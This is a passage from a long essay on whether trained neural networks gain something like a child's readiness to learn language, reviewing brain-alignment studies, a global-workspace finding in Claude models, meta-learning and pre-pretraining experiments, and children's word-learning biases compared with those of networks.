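In the Pythia study, AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided the problem of neighboring scans by testing their formulas on entirely different topics or stories. This roughly halved the trained models' scores on the Pereira recordings. But a passage about a new topic still has a first and last sentence, so sentence position could still raise scores. Trained models given random tokens in sequences of the same length scored lower than untrained models given the real text, so sentence length alone probably doesn't explain the untrained models' scores in this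 study.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who reviewed an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper, agrees in *Open reviews* (2025) with the criticism of random test sentences but objects to extending it to the whole field. The disputed recordings come from groups of only ten, five and five people, and mostly use short, simple texts. Nastase lists many studies that kept neighboring scans together, including some of his own. One study on the list, by Caucheteux and King, recorded about 100 people with MRI and 95 with another method, and found that better next-word predictors matched the brain better, which is one of the results that had disappeared in the small datasets. Many MRI studies since 2016 have also controlled for word rate. Hadidi and colleagues accept that many studies avoid the pitfalls they describe.

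Parra (2026) found in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* that the correlations between language models and the brain remained with fewer dimensions and new measures of similarity. They were also specific to models trained on human language. The large number of dimensions in language models therefore doesn't by itself explain the match.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. Jia required models to beat several strict controls and to reproduce patterns found across people's brains, and none of 146 combined comparisons passed. But only 35 of 414 basic prediction tests had a positive correlation even before the controls. Since the models barely predicted these recordings, the result is weak evidence about studies in which models do predict brain recordings.

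The evidence casts more doubt on whether networks and the brain share a mechanism than on whether they match. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither how surprising the words were nor how far the model compressed its information explained why some layers predicted brain activity better than others. The paper concludes that the match is robust but not very informative about shared mechanisms.

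*Only Brains Align with Brains* compared a wide range of vision models with brain recordings and found that very different models scored about the same. Even the best models often failed to reproduce how activity in one brain region relates to activity in others, although this pattern was very stable from person to person.

These criticisms weaken Wright's claim about mechanisms more than his claim about word meanings. Word meanings without context explained much of GPT-2 XL's success, so the map of word meanings like "boot" and "shoe" may well be what the model and the brain have in common. But GloVe has such a map too. And because brain-imaging studies mostly test healthy young adults, the match can't be used to separate what people inherit from what they learn.

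### A global workspace in a language model

One can also start from a theory of how the brain is organized and look for the same organization in a model, rather than predict brain activity. According to global workspace theory, many specialized brain processes work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which holds only a little at a time and makes its contents available to the other processes.

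Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the direction in a layer's activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. To do this they calculated

J = average of ∂(final layer's activity) ÷ ∂(this layer's activity)

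over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to say, rather than what it happens to say in one text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, "halfway" and "done" showed up in its internal activity, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues report three structural similarities to a workspace. These representations play their special role only in a band of layers, after early processing and before the model selects its next word. Only a few are strongly active at once. They also interact with more of the model's weights than other representations do, as one would expect if many processes write information to the workspace and read from it.

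The model's workspace differs considerably from the brain's. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. The model has no clearly separate processors, and it isn't clear whether information enters its workspace with the sudden burst of activity that the theory describes in brains. Gurnee and colleagues therefore claim that the model has many of the workspace's functions but only some of its structure. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed the work with a member of the team while it was in progress, and the team changed its report partly in response to their questions.

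The finding is good evidence that training can produce an organization nobody designed. It is less clear why that organization resembles the brain's. The resemblance could be convergence, since a common format that many processes can use would help almost any system that reasons in several steps. But Claude also learned from people who write about their conscious thoughts, which would favor recovery from human text. The method contributes to the resemblance too, because it selects representations that the model can put into words, and being able to report something is a standard sign of conscious access. Selecting for this did not guarantee the other similarities.

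In the most useful experiment for understanding language, researchers suppressed the workspace. Anthropic reports that Claude still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning. This is a little like the separation between language and reasoning in the brain. It also means that Claude's knowledge of grammar lies outside the workspace, however closely the workspace resembles the brain's.

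## Whether training can produce a readiness to learn languages

The networks that matched brain recordings or shared features across languages had already learned the languages researchers tested them on. A newborn knows no language, so her equipment can only affect how she learns one. On the strongest reading of Wright's third premise, training gives a network a counterpart of that equipment that prepares it to learn languages absent from its training data.

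One possible test of this readiness has two parts. A trained network should need less text than an untrained one to learn a new language. It should also have trouble learning unnatural languages, such as reversed English, because otherwise its training may just have made it better at learning anything. The new language should share little with those the network already knows. A network that knows English gets a head start in Spanish from shared words like "animal" and "hospital", which comes from its knowledge of English rather than a readiness to learn languages.

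### What a prior does

Researchers often describe this kind of readiness as a prior, an inductive bias expressed as the probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before it has any data. Bayes' rule, the formula from the discussion of what children hear, multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true.

Suppose a learner sees the strings AB, AB and ABAB, and considers two languages they might come from. The "repeating" language allows any number of copies of AB, and each extra copy halves the probability, so AB has probability 1/2, ABAB 1/4 and ABABAB 1/8. The "list" language contains only AB and ABAB, with probability 1/2 each. Sets of strings like these are called formal languages. The repeating language has the same pattern as the English phrase "under the vase on the table in the library", where A stands for a preposition and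 B for a noun phrase.

The three strings have a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 in the repeating language and 1/8 in the list. The data therefore favor the list by 2 to 1, because it wastes no probability on strings that the learner hasn't received. Now suppose the learner expects languages to be simple, and gives a language that takes n bits to describe a prior of 2⁻ⁿ. If the repeating language takes 6 bits and the list takes 10, the result is:

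| | Prior | Probability of the strings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 |
| List | 1/1,024 | 1/8 | 1/8,192 |

The learner now favors the repeating language by 8 to 1 and can predict ABABAB without having received it. A learner with no preference for simplicity would choose the list, and would switch to a longer list when it received ABABAB. The bit counts here are invented, but researchers use priors of this kind. For example, *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* simulates learners who choose among 4,096 possible languages and prefer those with a shorter code.

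In 2022 Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi built a Bayesian learner that favored simple descriptions. It learned many syntax-like patterns from ten or fewer examples, but it took up to seven days to learn a single formal language and couldn't handle a large collection of English text.

### Practicing how to learn

A neural network has no list of languages with a probability next to each. It does have starting weights, and gradient descent finds some languages sooner than others from any given start. Meta-learning is a way of choosing the starting weights so that learning goes quickly. One version works like this:

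1. Pick a language from some family of languages, and make a copy of the network.
2. Train the copy briefly on a few strings from that language.
3. Measure the copy's error on other strings from the same language.
4. Discard the copy, and adjust the original network's starting weights so that the same brief training would have led to a lower error.

The procedure repeats this for thousands of languages. If θ stands for the starting weights and θₖ for the copy's weights after one step of training on language k, then

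θₖ = θ − η × (slope of the error on language k at θ),

and meta-learning looks for the θ that makes the total of the errors at θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on as small as possible. Ordinary training on all the languages together would instead minimize the total error at θ itself.

The difference shows up even in a network with a single weight, w. Let the error be 4w² on language A and (w − 10)² on language B, so the best weight is 0 for A and 10 for B. With η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent covers 80% of the distance to the best weight for A, but only 20% of the distance for B. Ordinary training on both languages ends at w = 2, and meta-learning ends at w = 8:

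| | Start at 2 | Start at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Error before any further learning (A + B) | 16 + 64 = 80 | 256 + 4 = 260 |
| Error after one step on each language | 0.64 + 40.96 = 41.6 | 10.24 + 2.56 = 12.8 |

The network that starts at 8 does much worse at first but much better after one step. Meta-learning puts it close to the language that is slow to learn, since it can reach the other one quickly. So the weights that work best for using a family of languages aren't necessarily the best for learning one of them.

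### Starting weights as an innate endowment

In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to give a network the kind of knowledge that nativists attribute to children. They treated the starting weights as what the learner is born with, and further training as its experience of a particular language.

Their languages differed in how they divide words into syllables. According to one theory, every language has the same few preferences. For example, syllables should start with a consonant and not end with one, and speakers shouldn't add or drop sounds. Languages differ in which preference takes priority when two conflict. The form "kep" might stay the same in one language, become "ke-pa" in another through an added vowel, and become "ke" in a third through the loss of the last consonant.

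McCoy and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 such languages, then gave it 100 examples from each of 1,000 other languages. It got 98.8% of new words exactly right. The same network with random starting weights got 6.5%.

Unnatural languages were also harder for the practiced network to learn than normal ones. When the researchers reversed one or both of the preferences about syllables, for instance so that syllables should end with a consonant, the practiced network learned the normal languages 5.6 times more easily than the altered ones, compared with 1.2 times for the random network. For languages with no consistent ranking of preferences, the ratios were 97.1 and 3.6. But the practiced network's bias was soft, because it could still learn the unnatural languages, and it needed fewer examples to do so than the random network did.

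Some of what the network had learned was fairly abstract. It did well on words made entirely of sounds missing from its 100 examples, because it had learned during practice which sounds are consonants and which are vowels. But it had practiced only on words of up to five sounds, and its accuracy dropped to 59% when it had to extend a language to six-sound words.

This clearly passes both parts of the readiness test, though in a tiny domain. The test languages also came from the same family as the practice languages, which makes the test much easier than learning an unfamiliar kind of language.

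### From formal languages to English

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths defined a prior that favors formal languages with simple descriptions, drew 25,000 languages from it, and used meta-learning to train a recurrent network on them. They call this distilling the prior into the network. They published the work in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

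They tested the network on the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which were in the practice set. It learned nearly as well from few examples as the Bayesian learner did, and it was much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language. A network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children. These are some of the perplexities on new text, where lower is better:

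| Network and amount of English | Random start | Practiced start |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, all 8.5 million words | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Large network, half of the words | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| Small network, one thirty-second of the words | 57.4 | 51.2 |

With the whole collection, practice lowered perplexity by only 0.4%. With about 270,000 words, it lowered a small network's perplexity by about 11%, which makes sense because a bias matters most when data are scarce. Even that gain is much smaller than the tenfold saving on formal languages. The 56 test languages resembled the practice languages much more closely than English does.

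The practiced network was better at sentences that repeat a structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Repeating a sentence also made it more predictable, and this effect was stronger in the practiced network. Practicing on languages like the repeating one could plausibly explain both results. On most other points of grammar, there was no clear pattern in which network did better.

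The practice languages had at most ten symbols, and the English text had a vocabulary of 17,096 words, so McCoy and Griffiths replaced the network's word-representation layers with random ones before it saw any English. Whatever helped it learn English can't have been a map of word meanings, which is Wright's example of the equipment.

### Is it really a prior?

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020), a review, treats the starting weights in this kind of meta-learning as the learned prior, and *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues that meta-learned models can stand in for Bayesian ones when psychologists study people. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, dispute this for McCoy and Griffiths' network. They argue that a Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data at every point,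 while the network only starts with good weights and then reduces its prediction error like any other network.

That should make the network drift toward something like the list of AB and ABAB, which fits the data better than the true language does. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it for only 6 to 15 passes through 10 or 100 example strings. Well and colleagues found this kind of overfitting when they trained it for 55 passes. Its error on the examples kept falling while its error on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had also been examples. A Bayesian learner with the right prior doesn't normally get worse with more computation.

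They also object to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one language, some number of As comes before the same number of Bs. After 1,000 example strings, the network had a perfect score on the frequent strings, but it stopped at the right point only in strings with up to 38 As and too early in longer ones. With 100,000 examples, the limit was 45. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the actual rule, so it has no limit. Still, none of the network's 1,000 examples had more than 16 As, so it had learned something like counting, though not the rule.

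*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) offers an explanation that fits this. It proposes that meta-learning leaves useful mechanisms in the network's weights, rather than a preference for simple languages. These mechanisms, such as a counter, would be hard for gradient descent to find from a random start. When a new language requires counting, the network only has to connect the counter it already has.

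Wright could easily accept this explanation. He needs a functional counterpart of what children inherit, and a ready-made counter is at least as good a candidate as a set of probabilities. The overfitting is more of a problem for him. A child keeps hearing the same language for years without getting worse at it, so a network that learns well only if someone stops its training at the right moment lacks part of what makes a child a good learner.

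### Practice with brackets

Meta-learning directly rewards a network for learning quickly, unlike ordinary pretraining. Pre-pretraining is closer to Wright's case. The network first trains briefly to predict the next symbol in an artificial language, then trains on ordinary text, and nothing in the procedure rewards it for learning quickly.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compares several artificial languages made of brackets. In the simplest, every opening bracket has to close, as in ((())). Another has many types of bracket, and pairs of different types may cross, as in ([{])}. Human languages mostly nest one phrase inside another, but a few, such as Swiss German, also have connections between words that cross like these brackets.

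The crossing brackets worked best. A transformer with about a billion weights needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain error on English text without practice. After 500 steps of brackets it needed 1.10 billion in total, including the brackets, so the saving was

1 − 1.10 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 33%.

Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of English.

In experiments with a smaller transformer, Hu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for why practice on brackets helps. Practice on random symbols made the network worse at English, so not just any extra training helps. Strings that imitated which brackets tend to follow which, but didn't obey the rule that every bracket must close, helped less than strings that did. Practice on brackets improved the network's accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, while practice on more English of the same kind didn't. Too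 much practice on brackets was harmful, though.

The researchers also looked for the equipment inside the network. A transformer's attention consists of many separate units called heads. After the bracket phase, the researchers identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the whole network on English and switched off the rest. The network did better on English grammar with the bracket heads than with a random half of its heads, so it had reused machinery from the bracket phase. It did better still with all of its heads, so some of what it needed for English was in the other half.

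### A language acquisition device for a network

A nativist might expect practice material closer to human grammar to work better than brackets. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) takes its name from Chomsky's term and its artificial language from his Minimalist Program. A computer program builds sentence structures with Merge and two other operations. Agree makes the verb match its subject in number, and Move puts a phrase at the front of the sentence, as in a question with "what", and leaves a marker in its old position. The program then deletes all the words, leaving a string of brackets, grammatical labels and markers, so the network can't learn any vocabulary from it.

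Mita and colleagues gave a transformer with a billion weights 500 steps of these strings, followed by 25,000 steps of English. In one run, the network took 15,755 steps of English to reach the error that an unpracticed network had after 25,000. The saving was

1 − (15,755 + 500) ÷ 25,000 ≈ 35%.

The average was 29%, the same as for crossing brackets. Leaving out any of the three operations increased the final error. The network learned faster but ended up no better at grammar, scoring 75.5% on a broad test of English sentence pairs compared with 75.8% for the unpracticed network.

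The researchers then looked at unnatural languages. They trained networks on altered English and calculated

resistance = error on altered English − error on normal English,

which is positive if the altered version is harder. With reversed text, the networks that had practiced on crossing brackets had a resistance of about zero, so they learned English backwards as easily as forwards. The networks that had practiced on grammar-like strings had a clearly positive resistance.

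Mita and colleagues see this as a human-like bias. It may be narrower than that, because Move always shifts phrases to the left in the practice strings, and reversing English makes them shift to the right. A network that had practiced on the mirror image of those strings might well predict reversed English better than normal English. The other alterations didn't distinguish the networks that had practiced from those that hadn't. All of them predicted English less well when its words were locally shuffled, and better when a marker was added exactly four words after each verb, although no human language counts words like this. The markers may simply have been easy to predict, which would lower the average error.

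A simpler version of the artificial language, with a signpost next to each bracket that has a grammatical function, saved slightly more text (31%). Mita and colleagues suggest that the signposts help attention find the earlier symbol that belongs with the current one. This skill is useful for language, but also for computer code or anything else where distant symbols belong together.

### How much of the benefit is about language?

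Researchers have also tried pre-pretraining on material that has little to do with grammar, such as sorting tasks and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by fixed rules. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used formal proofs and found that they still affected how a network's layers divided up their work after 100 billion tokens of English. If practice on proofs or grids can prepare a network for English, then at least part of what it acquires is probably a general ability to keep track of structure, which is less specific than what nativists about language have in mind. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) rejects the grammatical interpretation in its title and notes that earlier studies used networks of at most a billion weights.

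The benefit also depends on how much English is available. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that artificial practice can help when there is little natural text, but helps less as the amount grows. This is what we should expect of a prior, which enough data will eventually outweigh. When every network had the same total computation, repeating the same 100 million tokens of ordinary text several times worked better than any kind of artificial practice. An engineer with limited computation would therefore do better to repeat the text. This is a weaker objection to the idea that training can produce readiness, because the comparison includes the practice in the network's computation, and we don't count human evolution as part of a child's listening time.

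A bigger difficulty for Wright is that in all of these experiments researchers chose the practice material because they expected it to help. McCoy and colleagues decided which syllables their network should prefer. McCoy and Griffiths generated all 25,000 languages with a single 21-kilobyte program that contains the prior they wanted the network to acquire. Mita and colleagues started from a linguist's theory of grammar. The experiments show that weights can hold a readiness to learn and that gradient descent can put it there, but Wright claims that this happens without anybody planning it, when a network trains on ordinary text.

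### What ordinary pretraining adds

McCoy and Griffiths also trained a network on the same 25,000 formal languages in the ordinary way, by mixing all the strings together and training it to predict the next symbol. It learned new languages much less well than the network that had practiced by meta-learning. This may be because, as in the one-weight example, ordinary training finds weights that work well on average rather than weights that are good starting points for learning. But ordinary prediction did produce a modest head start in the bracket experiments. Training on prediction can therefore produce some readiness as a by-product, though apparently less than training that aims at it.

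It is harder to find out whether a large language model has such a by-product, because the model already knows most of the languages one might test it on. If it does well in Portuguese, for example, one can't tell whether it had a good bias or just plenty of experience, a problem McCoy and Griffiths point out for such models in general. BERT preferred rules about phrases to rules about word order after pretraining, but that evidence has the same weakness.

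In 2020 Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky got around part of this problem. They trained recurrent networks on one language, froze everything except the representations of words, and let the networks learn new word representations for Spanish, so the networks couldn't benefit from words the two languages share. The earlier training still helped, especially when the first language's grammar was similar to that of Spanish. Training on piano music or computer code also helped somewhat. So ordinary next-word prediction passes the first part of the readiness test to some extent. The advantage of similar languages suggests that much of what carried over was the first language's grammar. An adult would also bring that knowledge to a Spanish class, but a newborn's equipment should work equally well for Spanish and Japanese.

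### Learning a language from the prompt

In-context learning is the best evidence for Wright here. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* describes it as another form of meta-learning, with the same weights θ for every task:

answer = f(θ, examples in the prompt, question).

Ordinary text already contains exercises in learning, so nobody has to design them. A novel introduces characters with their own ways of speaking, and a manual defines its own terms. A network that picks these up from the first pages will predict the later pages better, so gradient descent favors weights that make the network ready to learn from what came earlier in the text.

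However, this pressure is mostly to learn new names, words and styles. Long documents in a language that appears nowhere else in the training data are very rare, so a network gets little practice at working out an unfamiliar grammar. Nearly all its practice is in languages it will see again millions of times, whose grammar it can store in its weights.

A pretrained language model can still handle a new language surprisingly well. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models several hundred pages about Kalamang, including a grammar book, a word list and translated sentences. Kalamang is spoken by fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea and has almost no presence online. The best models of the time translated less well than a person who had studied the same pages. A year later Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that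 person. A network with random weights would produce gibberish however many pages it received, so this ability must have come from pretraining.

But the person in the comparison was an adult who could read English. Both the person and the model could follow a grammar book and link a Kalamang word to an English word they already knew. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the models' improvement came from the translated sentences rather than the explanations. The models were therefore learning from examples, as children do, but the examples came with English translations, which no newborn could use. The result shows that pretraining can make a model a good second-language learner, though a large part of that ability may be its knowledge of a first language.

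The test would be more informative if it included an invented version of Kalamang with an impossible grammar. If a model learned this version from the prompt as easily as the real language, its readiness would be a general ability to follow patterns. If its mistakes made the invented grammar more like a natural one, its readiness would look much more like what nativists say children have.

### How far this is from a child

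Pre-pretraining saves up to about a third of the training text, but the gap with children is far larger. After training on brackets, Hu and colleagues' network still used 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly 825 million words. That is more than twenty times the 35 million words that a child in a talkative family hears by age five. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on McCoy and Griffiths' work, argues that earlier attempts to show that models without language-specific priors can learn from a human amount of language all used easier tasks and much more data than children get.

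McCoy and Griffiths did stay within the amount of language a child might hear, using 8.5 million words. With that much data, practice on 25,000 languages made almost no difference to how well the large network predicted English. Practice greatly reduces the data needed only when the new language closely resembles the practice material, as with the syllables and the formal languages. A child learns whatever language her family speaks, and if she is born with a bias that makes this possible, nobody has yet described it well enough to build it into a network.

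## Learning a new word from a few examples

A child who already speaks some English still has thousands of words to learn, and she often needs only one or two examples of a word to use it sensibly. Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001) estimate that an ordinary child knows about 10,000 words by the age of five, which means learning more than five a day from birth. They call word learning a classic case of the poverty of the stimulus, because people say many different things in the same situation and the child has to guess which meaning goes with which word.

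### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". She writes down "rabbit", then tests her guess by pointing to animals and asking "Gavagai?" He agrees when she points to a rabbit and disagrees when she points to an owl. But a second translator might guess that "gavagai" means a part of a rabbit that is still attached to it, such as an ear. Every test would support that guess too, because there is such a part wherever there is a rabbit. The word could also mean a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or any of endlessly many other things.

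The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine thought there is no fact about which translation is right, however much evidence the translator collects. Psychologists who use his example usually assume instead that there is a right answer, since children end up using "rabbit" much as adults do. They ask what makes a child favor "rabbit" over "attached rabbit part" when everything she has observed fits both.

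### Four biases

One answer is that children have inductive biases about what words are likely to mean. Psychologists have proposed four in particular:

- The whole-object bias favors a whole thing, such as a rabbit, over one of its parts or properties.
- The taxonomic bias favors things of the same kind over things that go together, so a word for a dog extends to other dogs and not to bones.
- The mutual-exclusivity bias favors one name per object, so a new word probably belongs to something the child can't name yet.
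- The shape bias favors objects of the same shape over objects of the same color, size or material.

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) reviews the classic evidence that children favor some meanings of a new word over others. In 1984 Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson taught three-year-olds a made-up name for a German shepherd, and the children preferred to use it for a poodle over a bone. In 1988 Markman and Gwyneth Wachtel found that three-year-olds took a new word to mean a whole object rather than a conspicuous part of it. The same year Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a roughly U-shaped wooden object and called it a "dax". Children of two and three extended the name to other objects of that shape, even if the size or material was different.

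In the usual test of mutual exclusivity, a child sees a cup and an object she doesn't recognize, and an adult asks, "Where is the rif?" She picks the strange object. Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett used a similar contrast in 1978 in the first study of fast mapping, which is forming an initial link between a word and a meaning after only one or two encounters. An adult pointed children to a blue tray and an olive-green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive color, helped by wording that ruled out the blue tray. Only about half still remembered the link about five weeks later, which suggests that fast mapping is only the start of learning a word.

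None of these biases can be a strict rule. A child who always took new words to mean whole objects would never learn "tail", and one who allowed each object only one name couldn't call her dog both a Dalmatian and an animal. But one bias can help correct errors caused by another. If a child already knows "cup", mutual exclusivity gives her a reason to think a new word means part of the cup, such as its handle.

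### What three Dalmatians add

Even with these biases, a child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" can't tell whether the word covers Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum's solution uses Bayes' rule, with one assumption about where examples come from. If a speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers, then

P(examples | category) = (1 ÷ size of category)ⁿ,

where n is the number of examples. A small category gives a higher probability to each of its members than a large one does, and every further example multiplies the advantage.

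Suppose that there are 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals, and that the learner starts by thinking the three meanings equally likely. After one Dalmatian their probabilities are 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, divided by the total of 0.111. After three Dalmatians one has to cube each fraction first:

| Meaning of "fep" | Before any example | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|
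| Dalmatians | 33.3% | 90.1% | 99.9% |
| Dogs | 33.3% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Animals | 33.3% | 0.9% | 0.0001% |

This learner notices that three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant any dog. A learner who only ruled out contradicted meanings would learn nothing from the third Dalmatian, because all three meanings would still be possible.

To test the account, Xu and Tenenbaum taught made-up words to 22 university students with photographs, and to 36 children between three and a half and five with toys. The children were helping a puppet who spoke a different language. The examples were one object, three nearly identical ones, three of the same everyday kind (such as different dogs), or three from a broader group (such as different animals). These are the percentages of other objects to which people extended the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles:

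| Examples | Adults: same everyday kind | Adults: broader group | Children: same everyday kind | Children: broader group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three nearly identical | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three of the same everyday kind | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three from the broader group | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Both adults and children narrowed the meaning sharply after three similar examples. In this experiment the children heard the word three times even when they saw only one object, so they weren't simply counting how often the word and object occurred together.

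If a learner started out thinking all the categories equally likely, another breed of dog would have less than a 10% chance of being a fep after one Dalmatian, well below the adults' 76%. If the learner instead started out thinking "dogs" 30 times as likely as either alternative, another breed would have a 75% chance after one Dalmatian and a 3% chance after three. With the same invented category sizes, matching the children's 40% would require starting out thinking "dogs" between six and seven times as likely. Adults therefore seem to prefer everyday categories like "dog" more strongly than children do, and Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people acquire this preference from experience with words.

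The effect in adults is less stable than it appears from these figures. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) describes a replication by Lewis and Frank (2018) with 12 online experiments and 520 people. The effect was large when people saw the single example first, as Xu and Tenenbaum's students had, but it disappeared or reversed when the sets of three came first. Presentation order can't explain the children's results, because each child saw only single examples or only sets of three.

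Vera also used the replication to test whether similarity alone could account for people's choices. He used the internal representations of eight trained image networks to measure how close each test picture was to the examples. People extended a word less readily to more distant pictures. But they accepted only 1.1% of the pictures from the broader group after three nearly identical examples and 77.5% after three varied ones, while the average distances in the two cases differed only modestly. In an exploratory comparison, artificial learners with a fixed cut-off for similarity came fairly close to this jump, gaining up to 67 percentage points against 76 for adults. So a map of similarities, like the one in Wright's argument, provides much of what a word learner needs, but the learner also has to decide how similar something must be for the word to apply.

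### Where the biases come from

Xu and Tenenbaum leave open whether a learner's starting probabilities are innate or acquired. The shape bias is the best case for acquisition, because researchers have taught it. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) had 17-month-olds repeatedly play with unfamiliar objects and hear their names over nine weeks. All the objects with the same name had the same shape. Besides learning those names, the children came to expect that only objects of similar shape share a name, and they applied this to objects they had never seen. Smith and colleagues also report that the trained children began picking up new words much faster.

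The children acquired an overhypothesis, a belief about what categories in general are like. If names followed shape only half the time, the chance of five names in a row all following it would be 1/32. A child who notices the pattern can learn a sixth name from one example, because she already knows which property to look at. The shape bias would then result from learning words and also help children learn more of them.

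A nativist can accept all this and ask what made the lesson possible. The toddlers had to see the toys as separate objects, notice their shapes, and look for something that different names had in common, which nobody had taught them to do. Every learner needs some unlearned preference to start from, and in Xu and Tenenbaum's calculation a learner without one would take a word to mean only the examples it has seen. The experiment also doesn't show that untrained children get the bias in the same way. Some psychologists think children use shape mainly as a clue to what kind of thing an object is. In support of this, preschoolers rely less on shape when they have seen what an object does and its function explains its structure.

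The unlearned part doesn't have to be about words, though. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* cites evidence that babies are biased toward recognizing and tracking objects, which would make whole objects stand out before any word is attached to them. Mutual exclusivity may come from understanding people. A child may reason that an adult who wanted the cup would have said "cup", so "rif" probably means something else. Children are good at this sort of reasoning. In a 1994 experiment by Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton, an adult announced that she would "glip" a doll, did one thing and said "Oops!", then did another and said "There!" The children understood that glipping was the second action. Rico, the border collie, also matched new names to new objects, although dogs have not evolved equipment for language.

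### The same tests on networks

In 2017 Samuel Ritter and colleagues used the developmental psychologists' method to test image classifiers, and found that the networks matched new objects by shape rather than color, though nobody had built in this bias. Its strength varied a lot between copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights. Two years later Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that classifiers trained on a standard collection of photographs relied more on texture than on shape, unlike people. The two results are compatible, because shape may matter more to the networks than color but less than texture.

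Kanishk Gandhi and Brenden Lake reported in 2020 that standard networks lacked mutual exclusivity and tended to do the opposite, giving new objects familiar names. Gradient descent makes this understandable. Each time a classifier names a training picture, the step changes the score of each name in proportion to

1 − p for the right name, and −p for every other name,

where p is the probability that the network gave that name. A name that never occurs in training is never right, so its score only goes down. By the end of training, the network has in effect learned that unused names stay unused.

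Networks that match words to pictures, rather than choosing from a fixed list of names, can show mutual exclusivity, the tendency to match a new word to an unfamiliar object. Earlier research found this bias in a network trained on spoken English and images. In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on combinations of English, French and Dutch. The bias was generally weaker in bilingual networks than in monolingual ones, partly because the bilingual networks' representations of familiar pictures varied less, which made it harder to tell new things from familiar ones. The bias in these networks thus depends on how training arranges the representations, and needs no separate rule about names.

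Large models that handle both images and text also show only a weak bias toward matching a new word to an unfamiliar object. *MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them by showing scenes with familiar and unfamiliar objects and asking where the "dax" was. The models made some use of hints about where the dax stood relative to other objects.

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison with people. The researchers created pictures of 90 things, some familiar, some hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and some entirely new. They gave each thing a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for a chair. They then altered the pictures in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts or changing the color, and asked five models and 30 people whether the name still applied, on a scale from 1 to 7.

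For both people and models, adding or removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape. Changing the color had almost no effect on most models. In a separate naming task, the models used the made-up names least for familiar things. This resembles mutual exclusivity, but a model trained on many pictures of chairs labeled "chair" may simply have learned a strong association between the object and the word.

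The models also extended new words much too far. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average ratings were below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. When Tür and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL pairs of completely different objects, it rated the suggestion that both could have the same name a 6 in 30% of cases. So these models rank changes much as people do, but they are poor at deciding when a word no longer applies. All five date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may be better at this.

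### Practice at learning words from sentences

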